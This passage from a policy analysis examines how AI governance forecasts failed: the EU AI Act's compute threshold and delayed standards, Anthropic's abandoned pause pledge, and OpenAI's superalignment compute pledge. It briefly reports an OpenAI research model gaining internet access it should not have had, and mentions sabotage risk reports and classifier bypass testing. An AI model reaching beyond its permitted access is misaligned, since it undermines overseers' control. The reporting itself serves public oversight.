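|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Above 10^25, total by end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 165 |
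| Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, total by end of 2028 | 45 to 148 | 81 |
| Kumar and Manning | Within a factor of ten of the largest training run, new each year from 2025 to 2028 | 6 to 35 | 14 to 16 |
| Epoch AI | Above 10^26, total by 2030 | 61 to 528 | 235 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals. Epoch AI's range runs from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which a single computing cluster costs about $1 trillion, so it isn't directly comparable to theirs.

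The number of new models above the threshold rises every year if the threshold is fixed, but stays roughly level, at about 60 over the four years, if the threshold moves with the largest training run. This makes a big difference to a regulator that has to hire people to examine the models.

The number of models the Act covers may differ from these forecasts. Some models above 10^25 FLOP are available only in China, and some may generate only images or video, which Kumar and Manning weren't sure the Act covered. But companies that modify models could add to the total. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, but a regulator might count them as two.

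Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 is a reason to suspect that the forecasts for 10^26 are too high. Both forecasts extrapolate from years when leading developers used their savings from better methods for larger training runs. If several leading developers now release models below 10^26, as Anthropic has, the number of models above that threshold will grow more slowly. This would affect the forecast for 10^25 less.

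### Ordinary models above the line and capable ones below

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the definition changes as those models improve, but the threshold of 10^25 operations does not. In 2023 the threshold was about a fifth of the compute used for Gemini Ultra. If leading models now take about 10^27 operations, as David Sacks said in November 2026, it is about a hundredth of the compute they use.

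Suppose a European company trains a customer service model with 2 × 10^25 operations and rather dated methods. The model would have been one of the largest in the world in 2023 but may be mediocre in 2026. The Commission still presumes that it matches the most advanced models, so the company has to comply or argue that it does not. A rival with better methods trains a much more capable model with 8 × 10^24 operations. The presumption does not cover that model, so the Commission has to notice it, gather evidence and designate it.

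These two errors call for opposite corrections. Raising the threshold would exempt the customer service model but leave more capable models uncovered, while lowering it would cover the rival's model along with many ordinary ones. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the threshold would have had to fall to about 4.6 × 10^22 floating-point operations within three years to keep up. That is below the Commission's guideline for classifying a model as general-purpose at all, and it would cover hundreds of harmless models.

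### Proposals to change the number

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They think it should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 would include earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They acknowledge that better methods are a reason to lower the threshold. But there are also reasons to raise it: society may learn to cope with a capability that once seemed dangerous, and a regulator can examine only so many models properly. The JRC published the study, but neither the JRC nor the Commission endorsed its conclusions.

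They also suggest reviewing the number twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. A relative threshold would keep the Commission's workload manageable, as Kumar and Manning's figures show, but the Commission would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. One company's unusually large run could also exempt everyone else. If the record rose from 10^27 to 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, and the presumption would no longer cover a model trained with 3 × 10^26, even though the model would be no safer than before.

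Anthropic wants to lower the compute threshold in American law from 10^26 to 10^25, while Erben and colleagues wanted to raise the European one from 10^25 to 10^26. Erben and colleagues were writing in 2025, before outsiders knew how little compute some leading models took, and they warned that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. If the Commission followed that advice now, the presumption would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. The Commission could still designate them one by one, but the threshold is meant to make that unnecessary.

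The main test could be something other than compute. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another JRC study, which proposes the number of people using a model as a key indicator of systemic risk. This measure would catch an efficient model that millions of people rely on, but not a dangerous model with few users or one that a company uses only internally.

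France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. In early 2026, it made a review of the threshold a priority for the year but de-prioritized the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on an internal note. This is awkward because the criteria matter most for capable models below the threshold.

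By April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to cross it in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Lawmakers did not change Article 51 when they amended the Act in July, and the Commission began enforcing the rules in August with the threshold negotiators had agreed on in 2023.

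EU legislators expected the Commission to keep the 10^25 threshold current, and so far it has not done so. The delay may be partly sensible, since respectable arguments point in both directions and companies need to know what the rules are. But the Commission could have explained why it was keeping the number, and the power to update the threshold does little good without a deadline for using it.

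### High-risk rules without standards

The rules for high-risk AI failed for a more mundane reason. They require, among other things, good data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. These terms are broad, and a company selling software to rank job applicants might not know how robust its software must be. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details. If a company follows a harmonized standard, one that the EU has officially recognized, authorities presume that it complies with the corresponding rule.

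The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, the first harmonized standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still under development.

The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start them only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or by later deadlines if it had not. Parliament preferred fixed dates because they were more predictable, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions,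 as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports, and the Council followed on 29 June. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first set of rules would have begun, and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

This case is clearer evidence of a failed forecast than the Act's other two. The Commission's 2023 request gave a date by which it expected the standards, and in the Omnibus lawmakers cite the late standards as a reason for the delay, along with the lack of national authorities. But the Omnibus also relaxed rules unrelated to the standards, such as the duty to train staff in using AI. Many lawmakers evidently wanted a lighter Act anyway, and the missing standards were a good argument for one.

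### The case for and against the delay

The best argument for the delay is that companies would otherwise have had to guess what the standards would require. A firm might have spent a year building its own compliance system, only to replace it when the standards arrived. Small firms would have suffered most, since they can't easily afford to do the work twice. Some of the authorities meant to enforce the rules also didn't exist yet. Banks, which use AI to decide who gets a loan, welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). They still had to tell customers from August 2026 when they were dealing with a chatbot.

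A company can comply with the Act without following a harmonized standard, although following one is the easiest way to prove compliance. The Act also lets the Commission write common specifications itself if standards are missing. In the Omnibus, lawmakers acknowledge that these specifications were late too, so the Commission was partly responsible for the problem that postponing the rules was meant to solve. Postponement also gives companies that help write standards less reason to hurry if they expect the rules to be delayed until the standards are ready.

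The delay permanently exempts some systems, because the rules do not apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they take effect unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers for years, including new copies, without meeting the requirements. Under the original dates, the tool would have had to meet them from the first sale. The exemption also gives the company a reason not to improve the tool's design, since a big enough improvement would bring it under the rules.

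*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the Omnibus from the opposite position, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. It calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly postpone the requirements. On this view, better standards would not have fixed the rules. Someone who wants stronger protection can accept part of the argument, because a delay helps only if the EU uses it to do the missing work.

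Under the original timetable, companies would have had about 15 months between the standards' deadline and the first rules. To have as much time before December 2027, they would have needed a complete set of standards by September 2026.

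## Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework in which it promised to stop developing and releasing more capable models if its protections fell behind. It dropped this promise in February 2026. By then it had found that it could not tell clearly from its tests when a model became dangerous, that governments were slow to act, and that it might be unable to build the strictest protections on its own. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training for safety reasons, although neither had a written threshold that required it.

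### How the 2023 policy worked

The RSP consisted mainly of if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to have specified protections in place if a model reached a specified capability. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic needed stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic grouped these protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models.

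Anthropic would test each model for the capabilities that called for the next level of protections. Work could continue if the model fell well short of them, but if it came close, Anthropic had to pause unless those protections were ready. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had protections that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

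Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It later explained that it could not yet specify the right protections for models several generations away (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also promised to write the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat groups, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

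Anthropic left the later levels blank, which was a sensible way to avoid guessing. But its promise to pause covered those levels too, so it had committed itself to meeting standards it had not written.

### Tests at set multiples of compute

A company has to test often enough to notice a dangerous capability before the model has far exceeded it. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so using three times the compute with methods that are three times as efficient raises it ninefold. The testing schedule therefore allowed for algorithmic progress, which the fixed thresholds in American and European law do not.

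Anthropic also wanted a safety margin. A model was supposed to pass only if a model with six times its effective compute would still be below the threshold. The next test was due at four times the effective compute, so the margin would have been a factor of 1.5.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar plans. In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI called for tests whenever effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind, in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, a company that tests at every m-fold increase will test every

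t = ln m / ln G years.

With training compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving sixfold, G is 30. OpenAI would then test about every two and a half months, Anthropic every five and Google DeepMind every six. Anthropic's interval would be about six months if methods improved only threefold a year, and about three months if they improved sixtyfold. This twentyfold difference between estimates of how fast methods improve only halves the interval, but over three years it changes the modern equivalent of a fixed compute threshold by a factor of 8,000.

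So the schedule was fairly robust to a wrong forecast about algorithmic progress, but the tests caused more difficulty. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not confidently predict what a larger model could do.

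Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In version 2.0, published the same day, it dropped the sixfold margin and extended the three-month interval to six months, saying that the shorter interval had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Google DeepMind and OpenAI later dropped their multiples of effective compute when they revised their frameworks in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its own in version 3.0.

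### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be an important moment for the whole industry, when the company would put the required protections in place and use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act. In 2026 Anthropic admitted that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". This is a later account of what the company expected, but the original design supports it, because a sixfold margin makes sense only if testers can measure how far a model is from the threshold.

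Biological weapons are Anthropic's main example of what it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, since someone who can answer questions about viruses may still be unable to grow one. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

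Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 and activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without having established that any model had crossed the threshold. This is a good way to handle uncertainty when the protections are manageable. It works less well when the company can't put the next level of protection in place and would have to pause for a long time instead, because it would be stopping work over a danger it could neither confirm nor rule out, and would struggle to persuade anyone else to stop.

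The same problem arose with AI research. Under the old policy, a model crossed one threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. The timing looks convenient, though Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which met some of the requirements that crossing the threshold would have triggered.

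### What the ASL-3 protections achieved

The ASL-3 protections are the policy's clearest success. Anthropic developed classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also added access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security. It has kept these protections in place since and says their cost was reasonable.

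Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this without something like the RSP. Besides good classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to fit them into its products, other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partners that sold its models to follow the same rules. The RSP gave people with other priorities a reason to help.

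The security half of ASL-3 was less clear. According to Karnofsky, some staff thought it required that even Anthropic's own skilled engineers be unable to steal a model, while others assumed a lower standard. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the classifiers than from theft. That reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic still met the standard partly by narrowing it.

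The RSP also influenced other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed Anthropic. American and European rules now require frameworks of this kind.

### Help that did not come

Anthropic suspected from the start that it could not manage the highest levels alone. It recalled hoping that by the time its models were that capable, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help coordinate protections. Instead, governments moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness and economic growth, and safety gained little support at the US federal level.

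An earlier document, Version 2.0 from October 2024, supports part of this account. It let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, but Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. Anthropic evidently saw the government as the backstop if the companies could not restrain one another.

Anthropic also doubted that it could build the strictest protections in time. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which ranks security for model weights by level. The top level, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers it "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

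However, this example is weaker than it seems, because RAND's judgement about SL5 does not show that SL4 is impossible. Williams and Freund point out that ASL-4 security in the old policy corresponded to RAND's SL4, one level below SL5, and Anthropic moved SL4 out of its own commitments too. Karnofsky's argument is about time. He saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers within about two years unless Anthropic paused, perhaps for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

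A promise to pause doesn't strictly require the protections to be achievable, because its purpose is to make the company wait if they are late. Anthropic needed them to arrive on time only because it was unwilling to wait for years while its rivals continued.

### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most capable models. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

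| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Since version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If protections lag behind a model | Pause | Pause | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong protections that it has yet to match |
| Exception for what rivals do | In an "extreme emergency" | If a rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent protections | None needed, since stronger protections depend on rivals from the start |
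| Regular assessment | At every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | At every fourfold rise or after six months of later improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The two remaining duties to delay cover only models that could dramatically speed up AI research, and both are unlikely to take effect when many companies are competing. The first applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, so one careless company is enough to suspend this duty.

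Anthropic's firm commitments are more modest. It will maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals. Anthropic publicly grades itself against these goals but does not treat them as binding.

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. It needs an outside reviewer only when a report covers models above the AI research threshold and omits information that is important for judging the risk.

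### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

Karnofsky argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement about risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the policy's higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop work, at enormous cost and, he thought, with little benefit to the public. Staff were therefore under great pressure to conclude that a model was below the threshold or that protections were on track. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

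He also thinks the promises led Anthropic to put effort in the wrong places. Anthropic worked hard to stop thieves from copying its model weights and may have neglected more ordinary security as a result. The later levels motivated people less than ASL-3 had, because their requirements looked out of reach. Teams could either attempt projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

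Anthropic and Karnofsky explain the change a little differently. Anthropic lists "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three causes, along with ambiguous thresholds and requirements it could not meet alone. Karnofsky says the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws. He had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely, and had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025.

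But these explanations are hard to separate. A pause would have hurt Anthropic and achieved little because rivals would have kept going and governments would not have stopped them. If governments had been ready to impose the same limits on everyone, this flaw would have been much smaller. The failed assumption about governments therefore helps explain the change, even if nobody at Anthropic learned anything new about politics in 2026.

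### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. They say it presented the policy as binding, and that if it had meant the pause to depend on rivals, it could have written that plainly. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the policy.

The escape clause is a partial defence, because it meant the promise was never absolute. But the clause was in a footnote and was very narrow at first. According to Williams and Freund, version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections.

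Still, Anthropic rewrote the policy in advance instead of invoking the clause, and acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky argues that waiting would have been worse, because other companies would have learned that a safety promise can be scrapped as soon as it becomes inconvenient. This is a fair point about rivals, but a weaker answer to someone who relied on the original promise.

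Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first but came to like it more. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better to be honest about that than to leave in place a promise nobody will follow. They also value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, which give the public more information.

They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate protections would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause the same reaction. They also note that Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could weaken them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Other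 companies might copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Two of the revisions concerned the threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI research. In version 3.0 Anthropic set this threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. In April it clarified that "progress" meant progress in what AI systems can do, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that AI progress must be accelerating overall, so the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so the new policy had not removed the problem of ambiguity.

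Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test because progress compounds. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth (9²). In August Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR, which had seen the confidential version, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97, or 76-fold growth in the ninefold example. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

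On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this, and there is a good reason for it. As Zinner notes, by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research that produced it is over. A week earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it recognized a past acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, because Anthropic withheld some of them as commercially sensitive.

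Under the old policy, a similar threshold would have required much stronger protections, and a pause if they were not ready. Less than nine months after removing the pledge to pause, Anthropic announced that it had reached roughly the situation the pledge was written for, although the definitions differ and the old threshold might not have been met. That Anthropic was willing to announce this fits Karnofsky's view that people assess risk more honestly when the answer does not force a shutdown. However, a company selling shares also has legal reasons not to mislead investors about this.

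The Roadmap has had some early success. By April Anthropic had launched its planned projects in ambitious security research. In October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers, almost three months before the target date in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That goal was not trivial, since Anthropic had set it with only "moderate confidence", but missing it would not have stopped the company from training a new model.

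### Pauses that no threshold required

Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that no frontier company would pause or slow down much because of a policy like the RSP. OpenAI paused twice within the next eight months. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). When it resumed, it ran frontier training without live internet access.

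On 30 November Anthropic announced its own delay, postponing pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

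Read literally, Karnofsky's prediction has held up, because OpenAI was responding to events and Anthropic presented its delay as a voluntary attempt to meet a higher standard. But the pauses are evidence against the broader idea that a leading company would lose too much by stopping while its rivals continue. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of its announcement, although many things can move it in a single day.

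How much these pauses count depends on what qualifies as a significant pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial because American AI companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. Yet Anthropic's smaller experiments continued, and he expected them to make up some of the lost time. The pauses were also all far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought the strictest security might take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that companies should slow down but still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

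Some critics think Dario Amodei is offering far too little. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models for 14 days after training it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this waiting period inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous abilities. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

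OpenAI's September pause suggests why a company can pause more easily after an incident than at a capability threshold. Staff could agree that a model had reached the internet when it shouldn't have, even if they disagreed about how dangerous it was. They could also identify a specific fault to correct, which gave the pause a natural end. A model that might help someone build a biological weapon offers neither advantage. But Anthropic wrote thresholds for such weapons in 2023 because the first incident could kill a great many people, and pausing after it would be too late.

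## OpenAI's safety compute pledge and the White House and Seoul commitments

Anthropic publicly withdrew its promise to pause and explained why. OpenAI has never withdrawn its July 2023 pledge to devote a fifth of its computing power to controlling AI smarter than people, although the team it set up for this reportedly never got close to that share. Companies also made promises to governments, at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Wrong forecasts explain less here than in the earlier cases, because companies also broke promises they could still have kept.

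### A fifth of a fixed amount

OpenAI made its pledge when it set up its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of getting AI systems much smarter than humans to do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

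It is easy to misread this as 20 percent of all OpenAI's computing power. The words "to date" make it a fixed amount. If OpenAI had secured an amount S by July 2023, and its total later grew to g times S, then the pledged share of the total is

0.2S / gS = 20% / g

so tenfold growth turns 20 percent into 2 percent.

OpenAI's computing power did grow about that much. Its capacity, which it measures by the electricity it draws, rose 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025. The pledge's share of that capacity also depends on what "over the next four years" meant. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to one person familiar with the team, OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year.

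| Year | OpenAI's capacity | Share pledged, if 20% of the 2023 amount every year | Share pledged, if 5% of the 2023 amount every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 2.1% | 0.5% |

These shares are rough. By July 2023 OpenAI may have signed contracts for more capacity than it was running, which would raise the shares. They would be lower if we counted operations instead of electricity, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. The pledge has since shrunk further relative to what OpenAI is buying. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.4 percent of 10 gigawatts.

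OpenAI probably chose the fixed base deliberately, since "to date" suggests that it expected the total to grow. A fifth of its capacity in 2025 would have been 0.38 gigawatts, nearly twice its entire capacity in 2023. OpenAI therefore can't blame the growth of computing for any failure to keep the pledge, because that growth made the pledge easier to keep every year.

### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of the July 2023 amount. OpenAI gave it a much smaller allocation in the ordinary quarterly computing budget. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

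Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But when Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, later told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had left after struggling to get the resources they needed.

Five sources said the team's shortage of chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence in the company. Another, though, said the team had been short of chips from the start. If the five are right, the pledge depended heavily on one senior person being there to argue for it.

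OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the team into its broader research.

OpenAI appears simply to have broken its pledge, at least to the team, though a bad forecast may have played some part. OpenAI believes that more computing power would have brought it customers and revenue faster in these years, so every chip it gave the team had a cost, which it may have underestimated in July 2023. But ChatGPT had been out for seven months by then, and no statement from the time shows that OpenAI expected its chips to become less valuable.

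### OpenAI's reply

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". That summer a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, described it as 20 percent of the company's "computing resources", leaving out the fixed base. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the pledge and had always meant it for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated on social media that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported.

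The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's reading. OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", and it dedicated the computing power to a problem rather than to the new team, which it called its "chief basic research bet". But that problem was aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If it now counts that existing work towards the 20 percent, it has changed the promise.

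Altman's wording also makes the pledge sound bigger than it was, because he left out that the 20 percent applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Taken literally, the pledge gives OpenAI until mid-2027 to use the promised amount, and by now it could do so with a small part of its capacity. Outsiders would need figures from the company to tell whether it will.

### The four-year goal

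In AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said his team at OpenAI wanted to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to do the remaining work.

With about seven months left, OpenAI is still working on the first step. *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated AI researcher, which could also work on alignment, by March 2028, about nine months after such a system was supposed to have finished the work. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling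 responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

OpenAI will very likely miss the goal. In 2023 it called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success, so a miss would be a failed forecast about timing rather than a broken promise. OpenAI seems to have been too hopeful about how soon it would have a solution, but roughly right about how soon the problem would become urgent. It also wrote in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive this decade, and Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as those since 2023. Nobody can know whether the team would have done better with its full share of chips.

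OpenAI does now devote substantial computing power to one kind of safety work. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the computing power that work uses, which makes monitoring about a sixth of the combined total. The monitoring grows with the work it covers, whereas the 2023 pledge stays the same size. But OpenAI reported the 20 percent figure without promising to maintain it, and monitoring today's models is different from the research it promised in 2023.

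### What the White House commitments assumed

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognize AI-generated images and audio, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

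Commitments about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as models more powerful than GPT-4. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, singled out this explicit focus on frontier models as notable. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that it excluded any new model no better than GPT-4, and apparently any specialized model without GPT-4's breadth.

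The word "current" in the July 2023 White House commitments is ambiguous. Suppose GPT-4 scores 100 on some scale of ability, and three years later, when the best model on the market scores 300, a company releases one that scores 280. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover the new model. If it means the day of release, they don't, and a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never has to test anything. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Under that version, the commitments cover the model that scores 280 if the company's previous best scored 250, but they would not cover a cheaper model that scored 240, even though that model would be far more capable than anything on sale in 2023.

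Both versions rest on the assumptions that the most powerful models most need testing and that people can tell which models those are. The first has held up reasonably well, but the second has become harder to defend. Pachocki writes that it is "increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable" a model is as it passes humans in more areas, and that a model can be very dangerous without matching every human ability. For example, a model with exceptional hacking skills and mediocre judgement might not be "overall more powerful" than its predecessor. Still, there is little sign that companies have used this uncertainty to avoid testing their main models, so its main effect has been to make the promise less clear.

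The other premise was that government would follow with binding rules. The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and planned to pursue bipartisan legislation.

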